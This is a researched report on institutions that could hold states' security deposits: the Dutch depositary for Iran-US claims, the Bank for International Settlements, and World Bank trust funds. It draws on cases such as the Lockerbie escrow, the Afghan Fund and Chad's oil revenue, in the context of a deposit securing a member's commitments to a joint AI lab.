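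The Tribunal filled these gaps within a year of the Technical Agreement, while the lack of a rule for leftover money in Dollar Account No. 1 delayed Iran by more than four years. Preparation explains part of the difference. The four banks knew they disagreed about the fee, so they wrote into the contract a provisional split and a way to correct past payments once the Tribunal ruled.

### The payment record

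American citizens and companies filed about 4,700 private claims against Iran. The U.S. State Department put the resulting awards at more than $2.5 billion. In January 2016, the department announced that the Tribunal had resolved them all in its first 20 years, according to The Jewish Press (2016).

The number of awards against Iran is uncertain, but it must be lower than 604, the number that the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's own list had reached by March 2020. That list also includes partial awards, settlements that the Tribunal recorded as awards, and awards in Iran's favour. There were far fewer awards than claims partly because the two governments settled the claims of under $250,000 together, for a lump sum, in 1990. American officials then divided the money among the claimants. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs* lists 3,066 of these small claims and 1,066 awards.

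The small claimants did slightly worse than the large ones. They received all of their principal, about $41.6 million in total, but only 35 per cent of the interest that American officials had awarded. The lump sum was too small to cover everything, so the shortfall was not the custodian's fault.

Neither government seems to have identified an award against Iran that the account failed to pay. In the case the Tribunal decided in 2000, Iran's lawyers maintained that the account had paid every award fully and immediately. They had an interest in saying so, but the United States, which was suing Iran over the account, had just as strong an interest in naming an unpaid award. The United States replied instead that Iran also owed the claimants continuing security.

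If Iran's lawyers were right, the account has paid out more than twice its opening balance, partly because Iran refilled it for years before stopping. The Dutch and Algerian banks could pay only what the account held, but they kept paying a hostile government's creditors for two decades, even through the second hostage crisis, which held up the money in New York.

### The depositary today

The N.V. Settlement Bank still exists. De Nederlandsche Bank's latest annual report, from March 2026, lists it alongside its shares in the BIS and in SWIFT, the bank messaging network. The entry gives the company's location, ownership and equity, and the reason it is not consolidated, but no balance for the Security Account. It therefore does not show whether Iran's deposit stands at $500 million or a fraction of that.

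Only disputes between the two governments remain before the Tribunal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*. The account must stay open until the Tribunal's president issues the final certificate, and the United States has at least one counterclaim that could have produced another. The legal protection also remains in force. Overheid.nl's *Exchange of Notes between the Governments of the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (1981) shows no termination date for the treaty with Iran, and the Tractatenblad text of the Algerian treaty is current.

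Both governments have used the Netherlands for transfers again since 1981. For example, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal recorded a 1996 transfer from Dollar Account No. 2. In 2023 Iran announced that it had received $43 million from the United States in its bank account in The Hague (Otagh Iran Online, *Iran receives $43 mln in damages from US government*, 2023).

The largest of these payments came in 2016, when the United States agreed to pay Iran $1.7 billion to settle another dispute. De Nederlandsche Bank received $1.3 billion of it through the Federal Reserve, converted it to euros and made it available to Iran's central bank in cash. The Dutch finance minister told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Financiën* (2016) that this role had allowed both sides to make the payment with confidence. The money did not come from the Security Account, but the payment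 shows that the two governments could still agree on the same bank 35 years after the Accords.

### How far the Dutch example carries

The Netherlands was a founding member of NATO and a close American ally, so it was not neutral in the ordinary sense. Iran accepted it anyway, perhaps because the Algerian central bank had to order every payment and Algeria had just brokered the settlement. As far as the public record shows, the United States never asked the Dutch to withhold money that the agreements required them to pay, so it is unknown how they would have responded.

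The Dutch constitution also required parliament to approve the treaties. There was no time for that in July 1981, so the government brought them into force first and asked for approval in September 1982. Members had until 28 October to demand an explicit decision, and the Tractatenblad (1982) dates the approval to the following day, so parliament presumably approved the treaties tacitly. For fourteen months, the security rested on treaties that parliament could still have rejected. A host state with a more divided parliament, or a more controversial depositor, might not be able to do this, and a cautious depositor would want the vote before sending any money.

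The indemnity may be harder to copy than the immunities. Two governments can accept joint and several liability when each knows whom it would have to pursue. In an agreement with ten members, a small state might have to cover a loss caused by a much larger one and then try to recover the money from it. The custodian could accept separate, capped promises instead, but it would then bear the risk that some members wouldn't pay.

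The Security Account was also small enough for a medium-sized central bank to manage. De Nederlandsche Bank held foreign-currency assets worth €28.2 billion at the end of 2025, and the account's $500 million minimum is less than 2 per cent of that. A deposit of $50 billion would exceed all of those assets, tempt the host government more and be difficult to invest. The depositary could place the Security Account's dollars anywhere except the United States and Iran. If the depositors included most of the large economies, a similar rule would leave few markets big enough to absorb the money.

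Sanctions law has further limited who can hold a deposit. Before the 2016 payment, the US government confirmed in writing that De Nederlandsche Bank's part in it would not break American law. The Dutch authorities then gave the bank a licence under the European Union's sanctions on Iran, after consulting the EU's diplomatic service. Returning a deposit to a state under sanctions could need the same permissions, probably when nobody wanted to grant them. The founders of a new deposit should therefore obtain a standing exemption before the money arrives.

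The Netherlands is still a plausible host for deposits by Iran and the United States, but China or Russia would be unlikely to accept a member of both NATO and the EU. Switzerland is the traditional alternative, but it adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia in 2022. Brazil and India did not adopt them, and either might be acceptable to more depositors. Either country would have to show that its courts and central bank would follow a written release rule even under pressure from a large trading partner.

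The founders might not need a single state that everyone trusts. The 1981 settlement split custody between a country friendly to the United States and the country that had mediated for both sides. China and the United States could likewise each propose one custodian. This arrangement would protect the deposit better against theft than against a freeze, because either custodian could block a payment by doing nothing.

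## The case for the Bank for International Settlements

Founders who cannot agree on a host state could use a bank that belongs to no single state. The Bank for International Settlements takes deposits from central banks and is owned by 63 of them, including those of the United States and China. It already has the treaty immunities that the Dutch had to negotiate in a hurry in 1981. It has twice since 2000 held large sums disputed by hostile parties. Its record from the 1930s is much worse and includes the best-known case of a custodian handing money to the wrong people by following its instructions.

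### A bank built for reparations

Governments created the BIS at the Hague Conference of January 1930 to handle the reparations that Germany owed after the First World War. It opened in Basel that May, according to its website. Germany, a reluctant debtor whose creditors didn't trust it, was to pay the bank, which would divide the money among the creditor governments. Reparations collapsed within about two years, but the BIS continued as a bank for central banks. Its statutes still list acting as trustee or agent in international settlements among its purposes, so an escrow for states would need no change to its constitution.

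Under the bank's 1930 charter, which Switzerland granted by treaty, no government may expropriate, seize or restrict deposits at the BIS in peace or war. The Brussels Protocol of 1936 extends this immunity to assets that the BIS places with other institutions. Sixteen governments signed the protocol, and many more have joined since. It took effect for Switzerland in May 1937, according to the German text of the *Protokoll über die Immunitäten der Bank für Internationalen Zahlungsausgleich* (1936). A 1987 headquarters agreement with Switzerland adds that creditors cannot attach deposits at the BIS without the bank's consent.

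The United States did not sign the Brussels Protocol in 1936. A deposit in dollars usually ends up, indirectly, as a balance or a security in New York, where American law would have to protect it.

The bank can be taken to court or arbitration in some disputes. Its customers can sue it over banking transactions unless they have agreed to arbitration, so a depositor that thought the BIS had misread the release rule could bring a claim. A standing arbitral tribunal, described in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Arbitral Tribunal*, hears disputes over the 1930 agreement and the statutes. In 2001 the BIS forced its private shareholders to sell their 72,648 shares at 16,000 Swiss francs each (BIS 2003). Three of them challenged the purchase before the tribunal, which let it stand but made the bank pay a higher price.

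A dispute over Argentina's debt tested the immunities. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, investment funds that held its bonds won judgments against it and looked for Argentine property to seize. From the autumn of 2005, Argentina's central bank moved more than $2 billion from the New York Fed to the BIS. It was looking for "more protective jurisdictions", a phrase that Letters Blogatory's *Cases of the Day* quotes from the litigation. The funds pursued the money in Basel, but in July 2010 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruled against them because the BIS's immunities covered the deposits.

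The funds also failed to get the money still in New York, though that took longer to settle. They argued that Argentina's government controlled its central bank so closely that the bank's money was the government's. The Second Circuit (2011), a federal appeals court, rejected the attachments that July under the American rule that protects money a foreign central bank holds for its own account. An escrow might fall outside that rule, but the BIS's immunities suit a deposit better because they do not depend on whose account the money is held for.

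The same case should worry a beneficiary, because the funds had valid judgments and still could not seize the money. If a depositor owed damages and the release rule failed to work, a beneficiary with an award would be in the same position.

### The Lockerbie escrow

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. The United Nations and the United States put sanctions on Libya, and in 2001 a Scottish court convicted a Libyan intelligence agent. In August 2003 Libya accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials and agreed to pay the families up to $10 million for each victim, about $2.7 billion in all.

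Libya wanted the sanctions lifted before it released the money, but the families wanted the money held safely before that happened. By June their lawyers had narrowed the choice of custodian to the Bank of England and the BIS, according to OODA Loop (2003), a news digest. CBS News' *Libya OKs $2.7B Lockerbie Fund* reports that they chose the BIS and signed the escrow agreement on 13 August after an eleven-hour session in London. Libya began transferring the money a week later, a process that a State Department spokesman said would take days, according to Dawn's *Libya begins transferring Lockerbie compensation money*.

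The agreement tied each instalment to something that the Security Council or the US government would do. Fox News (2015) carried the terms as one of the families' lawyers gave them:

| Condition | Sum per victim | Condition met | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UN lifts its sanctions | $4 million | September 2003 | The families received it |
| The US lifts its own sanctions | $4 million | September 2004 | The families received it |
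| The US takes Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism | $2 million | June 2006 | Libya had already withdrawn it |

France, which had no part in the bargain, nearly prevented the first condition from being met. It threatened to veto the UN resolution until Libya made a promise to relatives of people killed in another bombing, of a French airliner in 1989. The Security Council then lifted the sanctions by 13 votes to none, with France and the United States abstaining, Dawn reported.

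The second instalment also came close to its deadline. The families could collect only if the United States acted in time, and Libya twice agreed to extend the deadline, first to 22 July 2004 and then to 22 September. President Bush ended most American sanctions on 20 September. His order also freed about $1 billion of Libyan assets frozen in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). That was nearly as much as the roughly $1.1 billion Libya paid out in that round.

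Washington was not ready to take Libya off the terrorism list. The money for the last instalment, more than $500 million, stayed at the BIS for some months until Libya withdrew it in early 2005. A Libyan central bank official confirmed the withdrawal to the state news agency without giving a reason, according to Fox News' *Libya Withdraws Lockerbie Victims' Money*.

Accounts differ on whether the deadline had passed when the money was withdrawn. The Congressional Research Service mentions a third extension, secured by American negotiators and the families' lawyers, to 30 April 2005. But *Off the Hook?* (Radia 2006), an ABC News report, dates the withdrawal to February 2005. An earlier Congressional Research Service report (2005) treats September 2004 as the final deadline. The September date seems more likely, since the BIS should not have released the money while an extension was in force.

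In May 2006, fifteen months after the withdrawal, the Bush administration announced that it would take Libya off the list. The last condition was about to be met, but the escrow account was empty. Libya had reportedly concluded that it no longer owed the final $2 million per family (OODA Loop, 2006). The State Department urged Libya to revive the escrow, but according to VOA, its spokesman told reporters that compensation was entirely an issue between Libya and the families' lawyers. The families' final payment had depended on a decision by a government that did not regard itself as a party to their contract.

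Libya finally paid because its other property was under threat. In January 2008 Congress changed the law on foreign states' immunity to let victims of terrorism place a claim on a state's assets in the United States as soon as they filed suit. By then American courts had awarded nearly $1.7 billion against Libya, and about twenty cases were pending. Congress had also held up the new American ambassador and the money for an embassy. In August Libya agreed to a comprehensive settlement, and by 31 October the US government had certified that it had received $1.5 billion (Blanchard 2008, *Libya*). The next month $504 million of the $536 million still due to the Lockerbie families reached their lawyers, the Associated Press reported.

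This time the money went to an entity under the US Secretary of State rather than a neutral custodian, and Libya regained its immunity from the lawsuits only after the full sum had arrived. By 2008 Libya was evidently eager enough to end the lawsuits that it would pay first.

The escrow delivered 80 per cent of what Libya had promised, on time, to the relatives of people killed by a Libyan agent. That is a good result by the standards of claims against hostile governments. The BIS appears to have done its job throughout. The problem was the release rule, which returned money to Libya if Washington took too long to remove it from the terrorism list, so delay worked in Libya's favour. Any party that receives the money at a deadline has a reason to let the deadline pass. If a state's deposit is security against its leaving the lab in breach of its obligations, the founders would at least want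 the deadline suspended while a tribunal was still considering whether a breach had occurred.

### The Fund for the Afghan People

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the US government froze about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves held in New York. The Taliban controlled the central bank, but Washington did not recognise them as Afghanistan's government. Relatives of people killed in the September 11 attacks, who had judgments against the Taliban, were also trying to seize the money through the courts. In February 2022 President Biden set aside half of it to benefit the Afghan people and kept the other half in the United States, where it might yet go to the September 11 claimants, according to Amu TV's *‘Afghan Fund’ board appoints two new co-chairs*.

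The first half went abroad that September, when the United States and Switzerland set up the Fund for the Afghan People, a foundation in Geneva that keeps its $3.5 billion in an account at the BIS. The bank said at the time that it would carry out the trustees' instructions and take no part in their decisions.

The fund has four trustees, of whom one represents the US government, one represents the Swiss government, and two are Afghan economists. The economists are Anwar ul-Haq Ahady, a former finance minister and central bank governor, and Shah Mehrabi, an academic in the United States. According to Greenfield of Reuters, Mehrabi also sits on the Afghan central bank's governing council. This gives the owner of the money a slight connection to the people who control it. Every payment needs a unanimous vote, according to *Afghan Fund Inquiry*, a report by SIGAR, the American inspector general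 for Afghan reconstruction. SIGAR also found that the fund's articles place no limits on what the trustees may spend the money on. American officials told SIGAR that they hoped eventually to return whatever was left to the central bank.

At their first meeting, in November 2022, the trustees agreed to invest the money prudently and to "further define potential disbursements", in the words of the US Treasury's *Readout of Fund for the Afghan People Board Meeting* (2022). They discussed options for payments again in February 2023. At their tenth meeting, in Washington on 16 June 2026, they approved accounts showing $4.11 billion at the end of 2025, up from $3.94 billion a year earlier, according to a statement by the Afghan Fund (2026).

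That increase is about 4.3 per cent, roughly what safe dollar investments would have earned, so little or nothing can have gone out. The Afghan Fund describes its purpose as making targeted payments to ease Afghanistan's economic crisis, but its trustees do not appear to have announced any payment for the country's benefit. *Do Afghan lives matter?* (Niland, 2026), an opinion piece for Swissinfo, called on the fund to finally start rebuilding the central bank's capital. In November 2026 the Taliban's economy minister was still asking the United Nations mission in Kabul to help get the reserves released (Pajhwok Afghan News, *Hanif urges UNAMA to help lift sanctions, release Afghanistan’s frozen reserves*, 2026).

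The BIS has done well here as a custodian. In four years neither the Taliban nor any American creditor has got hold of the fund, and it has grown by about $600 million. The trustees must agree unanimously on payments, which makes the money very hard to misuse but also lets any trustee, including the American one, block every payment indefinitely. There is no tribunal to break a deadlock and apparently no date by which the money must be returned to Afghanistan.

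The fund is weaker evidence on whether states would choose the BIS for themselves. The United States, rather than the Afghan central bank, decided to put the money in Basel, having already frozen it, and the Taliban condemned the transfer. An Afghan might reasonably see the arrangement as the same American freeze, with the money now held in Switzerland.

### Two failures in the 1930s

The BIS's first big trusteeship ended in default. As part of the reparations settlements, investors in the United States and Europe had lent Germany 800 million gold marks in 1924 through the Dawes Loan and about $300 million in 1930 through the Young Loan. The BIS was trustee for the holders of the Young bonds but only the paying agent for the Dawes bonds, working for a separate group of trustees. Germany sent the BIS regular payments on both loans, and the BIS passed them on to the bondholders.

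In mid-1934 Germany stopped sending the full amount in foreign currency. The BIS protested but could do little else. The bondholders had been promised equal treatment wherever they lived, but Germany now made separate deals with their governments. Britain bought more from Germany than it sold there, so it could threaten to withhold what British importers owed German exporters, and British bondholders kept receiving interest. The United States had no such leverage, and American bondholders did worse. West Germany agreed in 1953 to settle the debts, and the last payments came in October 2010.

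It is hard to blame the BIS for this, because it never held a reserve that could have covered the debt, only each payment as it came in. Even the Dawes Loan's claim on German customs duties and excise taxes depended on collectors who worked for Germany. Any deposit that a state promises to build up over several years would have the same weakness. Until the money arrives, the beneficiary has only a government's promise to pay, however prestigious the bank chosen to hold the deposit.

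The second failure involved gold already on deposit. German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Three days later an official from the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, made the directors of the Czechoslovak national bank sign two orders. The first was for the BIS to move 23.1 tonnes of gold from the Czechoslovak account to the Reichsbank's. The second was for the Bank of England to move almost 27 tonnes, which it held directly for the Czechoslovak bank, to the BIS.

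The BIS carried out the first order within days. It kept the gold at the Bank of England, so instead of shipping any, it asked the Bank to transfer the gold from one BIS account to another. The Reichsbank soon disposed of it. The order bore the right signatures, and the BIS's Dutch president, Johan Beyen, saw no legal ground for refusing it, although newspapers had reported what had happened in Prague. The French wanted the central banks to block the transfer, but Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, thought central banks should not interfere with the BIS for political reasons.

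The bank's immunity made the transfer harder to stop. When members of parliament demanded to know why Britain had let the gold go, the finance minister, Sir John Simon, said the government's lawyers believed that the protocols of 1930 and 1936, which protected the BIS's deposits from seizure, prevented the government from intervening. The governments that wrote the protocols had in mind a state that seizes deposits by decree, and made no provision for one that takes control of the account holder.

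The Bank of England had not carried out the second order when Britain froze Czechoslovak assets later that month, so that gold stayed where it was. It had the weaker legal protection, but it was saved because a government was free to intervene.

### What to do about an order given under duress

An escrow would have prevented the simplest form of this kind of seizure. The Czechoslovak gold was an ordinary deposit, which its owner could withdraw at any time. An invader who captured Bank Markazi could not have emptied the Security Account by sending an order from that bank alone, because it would also have needed the Algerian central bank's cooperation.

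But every release rule depends on somebody's signature, and that person can be threatened. If the rule lets the beneficiary give up its claim, an invader could force the beneficiary's central bank to do so. If three arbitrators can release the money, someone might threaten them. To reduce this risk, the rule could require two certificates from institutions in different countries. It could also require a delay of perhaps 30 days between certificate and payment, since a two-week delay in March 1939 would probably have saved all the gold.

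The founders could also let the custodian suspend payment if it has good reason to think that an order was forced. Somebody would then have to decide who speaks for a state after an invasion or a coup. In 1939 the BIS took the people in charge of the central bank's offices to be the central bank. In 2022 the United States refused to accept the signatures of the people in charge in Afghanistan, and Afghans have gone more than four years without the use of the money. The first approach can give a deposit to a conqueror, and the second lets a powerful state keep it from a government it dislikes. A sensible clause would stop payments after an invasion or a coup and send the question to a named tribunal, with a time limit. The BIS should not decide the question itself, because its staff are bankers and its directors work for interested governments.

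### Who runs the BIS

The central bank governors of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats on the board, a legacy of the bank's founding in 1930. Together they can appoint one more director from one of their countries, in practice the president of the New York Fed. The board can elect up to eleven other governors. China's has served since 2006, and India's and Brazil's have also served. Decisions generally need a simple majority, so no country has a formal veto, but Western central banks can usually block a decision if they act together.

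A narrower veto matters more to a deposit. Before the BIS carries out a financial operation in a particular currency or market, its statutes require it to let the central bank concerned object, and an objection stops the operation. The Federal Reserve could therefore prevent the BIS from investing a deposit in dollars, and the People's Bank of China could do the same for renminbi. The founders could get the central banks' written consent beforehand, or spread the deposit over several currencies and some gold.

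The strongest reason for a country like China to hesitate is how the BIS treated Russia. In March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the BIS suspended the Russian central bank from its services and meetings, even though Russia had been a shareholder since the 1990s. The BIS said it would not let anyone use it to get round sanctions. Its immunities stop governments and creditors from seizing what it holds, but they do not oblige it to keep serving a customer.

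Russia had invaded its neighbour, and few European banks would have acted differently from the BIS. But a depositor has to plan for the day when most of the board regards it as an aggressor, because that is also when it will most want its money back. A deposit agreement should say that suspension from the bank's ordinary services does not affect the escrow, and should specify where the money goes if the BIS feels unable to continue. Even then, the depositor would be trusting a Western-leaning board to honour those terms under pressure.

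The BIS holds deposits worth several hundred billion dollars, so a $50 billion deposit would be large but manageable for it, whereas the same deposit would overwhelm the Dutch central bank.

### Would it accept a deposit that could be forfeited?

The BIS serves only central banks and public institutions, as it said in a fraud warning that Panama's Superintendency of Banks passed on to local banks in *Circular No. 033-2003* (2003). Its statutes also forbid it to open current accounts in the name of governments. A member state would probably have to pay in through its central bank, or the members could set up a foundation to hold the account, as the United States and Switzerland did for the Afghan money. With a foundation, a quarrel with one country's central bank would not automatically close the account.

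The Lockerbie escrow shows that the BIS will hold money that one party may lose under agreed conditions. Those conditions were easy to verify, however, because anyone could check whether the Security Council had lifted its sanctions. A breach by a member leaving a joint AI lab would be much harder to establish, and the BIS would be no more willing than any other bank to rule on it. Its insistence in 2022 that it would only follow the Afghan trustees' instructions suggests that it would ask for a certificate from some other body, complete on its face, that leaves the bank nothing to judge.

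Even on those terms, the BIS would have something to lose. Paying a forfeited deposit to the remaining members would mean taking money from one shareholder, perhaps a very large one, and giving it to others whose governors sit on the board. The loser would probably accuse the bank of taking sides and might withdraw its other reserves. The BIS has never had to do this to a great power. Libya in 2003 was a small customer that wanted to be rid of sanctions, and the Taliban were not a customer. No treaty obliges the BIS to accept the job.

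## The case for a World Bank trust fund

The World Bank already holds governments' money in trust and pays it out on other people's instructions, so the founders of a deposit would have little new to set up. The Bank's audited accounts, *Modified Cash Basis Trust Funds* (2025), show $52.8 billion in trust on 30 June 2025, excluding some funds that report separately. But governments give away the money they pay into these funds, whereas a depositor that keeps its promise expects its money back.

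### Managed funds and limited trusteeship

The Bank runs some of its trust funds itself. It prepares and supervises the projects, and sometimes carries them out. These funds held $16.8 billion in June 2025.

Another $35.4 billion was in financial intermediary funds, where the Bank is a limited trustee and a separate governing body decides on payments. The World Bank's *Understanding Financial Intermediary Funds* (2024) describes the usual arrangement as "grants-in grants-out", in which governments give money to the fund and the fund gives it to organisations that run projects. In October 2024 the Bank was trustee of 26 such funds. Separate units of the Bank also hosted the secretariats of 18 and carried out projects for 20, but the Bank had no vote on how any of the funds spent the money.

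An escrow would need the second kind of fund, because a custodian should not decide how to use the deposit. The governing body could be a tribunal, or it could be required to follow a tribunal's rulings.

### From agreement to transfer

A fund that the Bank set up for Ukraine in 2024 shows how the money moves. The World Bank's *FORTIS Ukraine FIF Governance Framework* (2024) lays down these steps:

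1. A contributor signs an agreement with the Bank as trustee and pays in.
2. An approved organisation, such as the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, requests money for a project that Ukraine has endorsed.
3. The secretariat checks that the request is complete and follows the rules.
4. The governing committee approves an allocation.
5. The secretariat notifies the trustee, which transfers the money.

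The committee began with Canada, Japan and the United States as its voting members. Its members try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, and an abstention counts as a yes. Each country has one vote however much it pays in, so Canada and Japan could in principle approve a payment that the United States opposed. Ukraine attends without a vote.

The trustee has no duty to check whether the committee's decisions are sound. The Dutch depositary treats the Tribunal's awards the same way, and this approach would suit a deposit. The Bank's responsibility also ends with the transfer. In a similar fund for Gaza, the Bank will not take part in any attempt to recover misused money, according to the World Bank's *Establishment of a Financial Intermediary Fund for Gaza Reconstruction and Development* (2025). Misuse would rarely matter for a forfeited deposit,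 because the beneficiary may spend it as it likes. But if arbitrators later reversed their decision, the depositor would have to seek repayment from the beneficiary without the Bank's help.

### Fees, investments and immunities

The Bank charges for its work at cost. In the year to June 2025 it charged the intermediary funds it holds $29 million, about 0.1 per cent of their average balance. The Dutch depositary's first fee was 0.18 per cent, though on a far smaller sum. The Ukraine fund pays the Bank's costs from its own money, much as the Dutch depositary deducts Iran's half of its fee from the interest.

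The Bank keeps trust money apart from its own and invests all the trust money in a single pool, which it divides into portfolios with different horizons and levels of risk. The pool consists mostly of government bonds, bank deposits and similar assets, with some asset-backed securities and a few shares. Its value can fall, and if a $10 billion deposit lost 2 per cent, somebody would have to decide whether the depositor owed another $200 million. Pooling also makes it harder to copy the Dutch rule against investing in either party's country, so the founders would probably need to ask for a separate portfolio.

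The Bank's founding treaty, the 1944 Articles of Agreement, forbids governments to confiscate or otherwise seize its assets, wherever they are. Courts may not attach those assets until somebody has won a final judgment against the Bank itself, so a judgment against the depositor would not be enough. American law also bars private creditors from obstructing payments that the Bank makes to a foreign state or on that state's order.

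The treaty protects the Bank's own property. That protection ought to cover money the Bank holds in its name for others, but the founders would be wise to put this in writing. They would also need an arbitration clause, because the Articles bar member states from suing the Bank. Without one, a state that thought the Bank had wrongly paid out its deposit could not go to court, although a customer of the BIS can.

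### Ukraine and Gaza: how fast a fund can start

The Bank's directors approved the Ukraine fund on 10 October 2024. Russia was the only country to object, according to ThePrint. Two months later the United States transferred $20 billion to the fund, its share of a $50 billion G7 loan. Devex's *How the US helped protect a $20B promise to Ukraine* (2025) explains that income from Russia's frozen reserves was to cover the cost. By comparison, the four banks took seven months in 1981 to arrange a $1 billion account.

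VOA reported that President Biden's administration wanted the money out of American hands before Donald Trump took office in January, so that the next administration could not take it back. Deposits carry the same risk, because a state may intend to keep its promise when it posts one, but the other members also have to worry that whoever wins its next election might not.

The United States seems to have been unable to take its money back, at least for the first months. In the year to June 2025, the trust funds in the Bank's accounts refunded a total of only $120 million to all governments, so the United States cannot have recovered more than that from its $20 billion. But the new administration may never have tried.

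The Gaza fund started even faster. The UN Security Council called for it on 17 November 2025, and the Bank's directors approved it three days later. According to the World Bank's summary of the meeting, they knew it might open without the usual minimum number of contributors or level of contributions. The Bank was to transfer the money to the Board of Peace, a new body chaired by President Trump. The Bretton Woods Project's *Banga's decision to join US-led Board of Peace raises questions* (2026) cites press reports that Trump could veto decisions made by a majority of the board's members. If one government controls the instructions, the Bank's neutrality as a limited trustee is worth little to the others.

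The World Bank can open an account in days, but it cannot make governments pay into it. Pledges for Gaza came to $17 billion. By 27 May 2026 no donor had paid anything into the Gaza fund, according to an unnamed source quoted by AFP in Hürriyet Daily News' *Board of Peace's official Gaza fund is empty* (2026). The source said this was because the fund was for reconstruction, which had not begun. But Statement's *Gaza Reconstruction Fund Empty Despite Billions in Pledges* (2026) reports that some donors had sent or earmarked money elsewhere, including through a JPMorgan account with looser transparency requirements.

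Under its terms for Gaza, the Bank accepts contributions only if they are "not the subject of any international claims". Iran's money in 1981 was the subject of thousands of claims. A new deposit from a state's own treasury might meet this condition when it arrived, but a security deposit exists so that somebody can later claim it. The Bank would have to agree to different terms to hold one.

### Chad's oil money

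The World Bank once tried to police an account that a state badly wanted to control. In the 1990s, a group of oil companies led by Exxon wanted to build a pipeline from southern Chad through Cameroon to the Atlantic. They and their banks would go ahead only with an international development agency as a partner. Chad was one of the poorest countries and had a long history of civil war, so the World Bank feared that the oil revenue would pay for weapons and corruption. It agreed to help on the condition that Chad first accept limits on how it could use the revenue.

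Chad did so in its Petroleum Revenue Management Law of 1999. The companies would pay the government's royalties and dividends into an escrow account in London, held at Citibank according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chad's Oil Troubles*. The money would first repay Chad's loans from the World Bank and the European Investment Bank. The law reserved a tenth of the royalties and dividends for a Future Generations Fund and most of the rest for "priority sectors" such as health, education and roads. A committee that included civil society representatives had to approve the spending. The news report *Chad Backs Out of Pledge* noted that taxes on oil profits went straight to the treasury instead of into the account.

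The first warning came in August 2000, when Chad spent a large part of a $25 million bonus from the companies on military equipment. The agreement didn't cover the bonus, but the Bank thought the purchase violated the agreement's spirit. The Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), a review by the Bank's own evaluators, describes what followed in unusual detail.

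Oil began to flow in late 2003, earlier than planned, and prices rose. During 2005 the government pressed the Bank to let it change the law. The Bank refused, and on 29 December Chad changed the law anyway. It abolished the Future Generations Fund, used its $36 million to cover the budget deficit, and added security, justice and territorial administration to the priority sectors. The government later argued that it had not acted unilaterally, because parliament had responded to civil society groups that opposed the fund, but the evaluators did not find this convincing.

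A week later the Bank froze Chad's withdrawals from the London account and suspended payments on all eight of its projects in the country, which were still due about $124 million, according to Inter Press Service. Chad then threatened to halt oil production, the Mail & Guardian reported. It also asked the oil companies to stop paying into the account, and they did so for a time after obtaining a waiver from the two lending banks. The evaluators mention unconfirmed reports that Chad had threatened to nationalise the companies' operations. One person they interviewed said the lockbox had turned out to be flimsy.

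The two sides settled in stages during 2006. Chad promised to spend 70 per cent of its whole budget on the priority sectors, which no longer included security. In return, the Bank released the account, resumed its payments and accepted the abolition of the Future Generations Fund. In 2007 Chad spent only about 58 per cent on those sectors, mainly because military spending had risen sharply.

By 2008 the Bank wanted to leave. It raised early repayment informally with the government in March and asked for it directly in August. Chad repaid the remaining $65.7 million on 5 September. In a statement reposted by Climate Diplomacy as *World Bank cancel's oil deal with Chad* (2008), the Bank conceded that the arrangements behind its involvement "were not working".

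### Why a poor country could walk away

The Bank's leverage over Chad depended on the country being poor, as it was when it signed. The pipeline then raised the government's annual revenue from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008, almost 90 per cent of it from oil. Sudan Tribune's *World Bank cancels funding of Chadian oil pipeline* (2008) put Chad's expected oil income for 2008 at $1.4 billion, so the final repayment equalled about 17 days of oil income. The threat to withhold aid was serious in 2000 but only a minor inconvenience by 2008. Rebels had also attacked the capital twice by then, and a government fighting for survival will tolerate a lot of disapproval from Washington.

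Like the BIS's trusteeship for Germany's bondholders, the account depended on a stream of new payments. The Bank could freeze what was already in London, but the next month's money came from companies whose wells were in Chad. (The Security Council has filled a fund from a state's oil revenue, by order, which is a stronger position than a lender's.)

The Bank's rights over the London account also depended on its loan, so the borrower could end them by repaying it. Iran cannot close the Security Account by settling some other debt. A deposit that secures a promise should stay in place until the promise expires, even if the depositor pays off its other debts.

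The evaluators rated the programme unsatisfactory but concluded that Chad probably spent more on the priority sectors than it would have without the Bank. They mainly blamed the government's lack of commitment, and thought no other design would have met the programme's goals without that commitment. They may be right about a programme that had to direct a national budget for decades. But a security deposit requires less of a government, because the custodian needs its cooperation only when the government makes the deposit.

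In Chad, the Bank had lent the money and made its support conditional on the law. It then decided for itself that Chad had broken the agreement, and imposed the penalty. No tribunal considered Chad's side. Because the Bank was not a neutral custodian, the case is poor evidence of how it would behave as a limited trustee. It does suggest that a state with loans from the Bank might doubt that the Bank would keep its roles as lender and trustee separate.

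### Afghanistan: donors change their minds

The Afghanistan Reconstruction Trust Fund, which the Bank had managed since 2002, was a large source of money for the Afghan government's budget. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the Bank stopped the payments. In December the donors agreed to send $280 million from the fund to UNICEF and the World Food Programme. In March 2022 the Bank's directors approved a plan to spend more than $1 billion through UN agencies and other organisations, outside the Taliban's control. When the Taliban kept girls out of secondary school later that month, the Bank put about $600 million of projects on hold.

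The fund survived, renamed the Afghanistan Resilience Trust Fund, and disbursed $0.5 billion in the year to June 2024, according to the World Bank. Afghans have benefited far more from this money than from the central bank reserves at the BIS. The donors could redirect it without settling who was entitled to speak for Afghanistan, because the money had been theirs and they still had a say in its use.

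Donors' freedom to change the plan is good for aid but dangerous for a deposit. The Afghan government lost money it had expected when the donors changed the plan. A beneficiary that has relied on a deposit for ten years needs a right to it that the other members cannot vote away. The Ukraine fund offers a partial remedy, because its voting members must all agree to any change in its rules. In a deposit agreement, both the depositor and the beneficiary would have to be voting members.

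### Gifts and deposits

The strongest argument for the Bank is that it could start soon and almost every country already belongs to it. Its 189 members include the United States, China, Russia and Iran. Non-members can pay in too, as the Gates Foundation does. The Bank has standard contracts, and its staff have handled a single contribution of $20 billion. Auditors give an opinion each year on the accounts and the controls behind them, and the 2025 opinions were clean. The published accounts list the balance of each fund.

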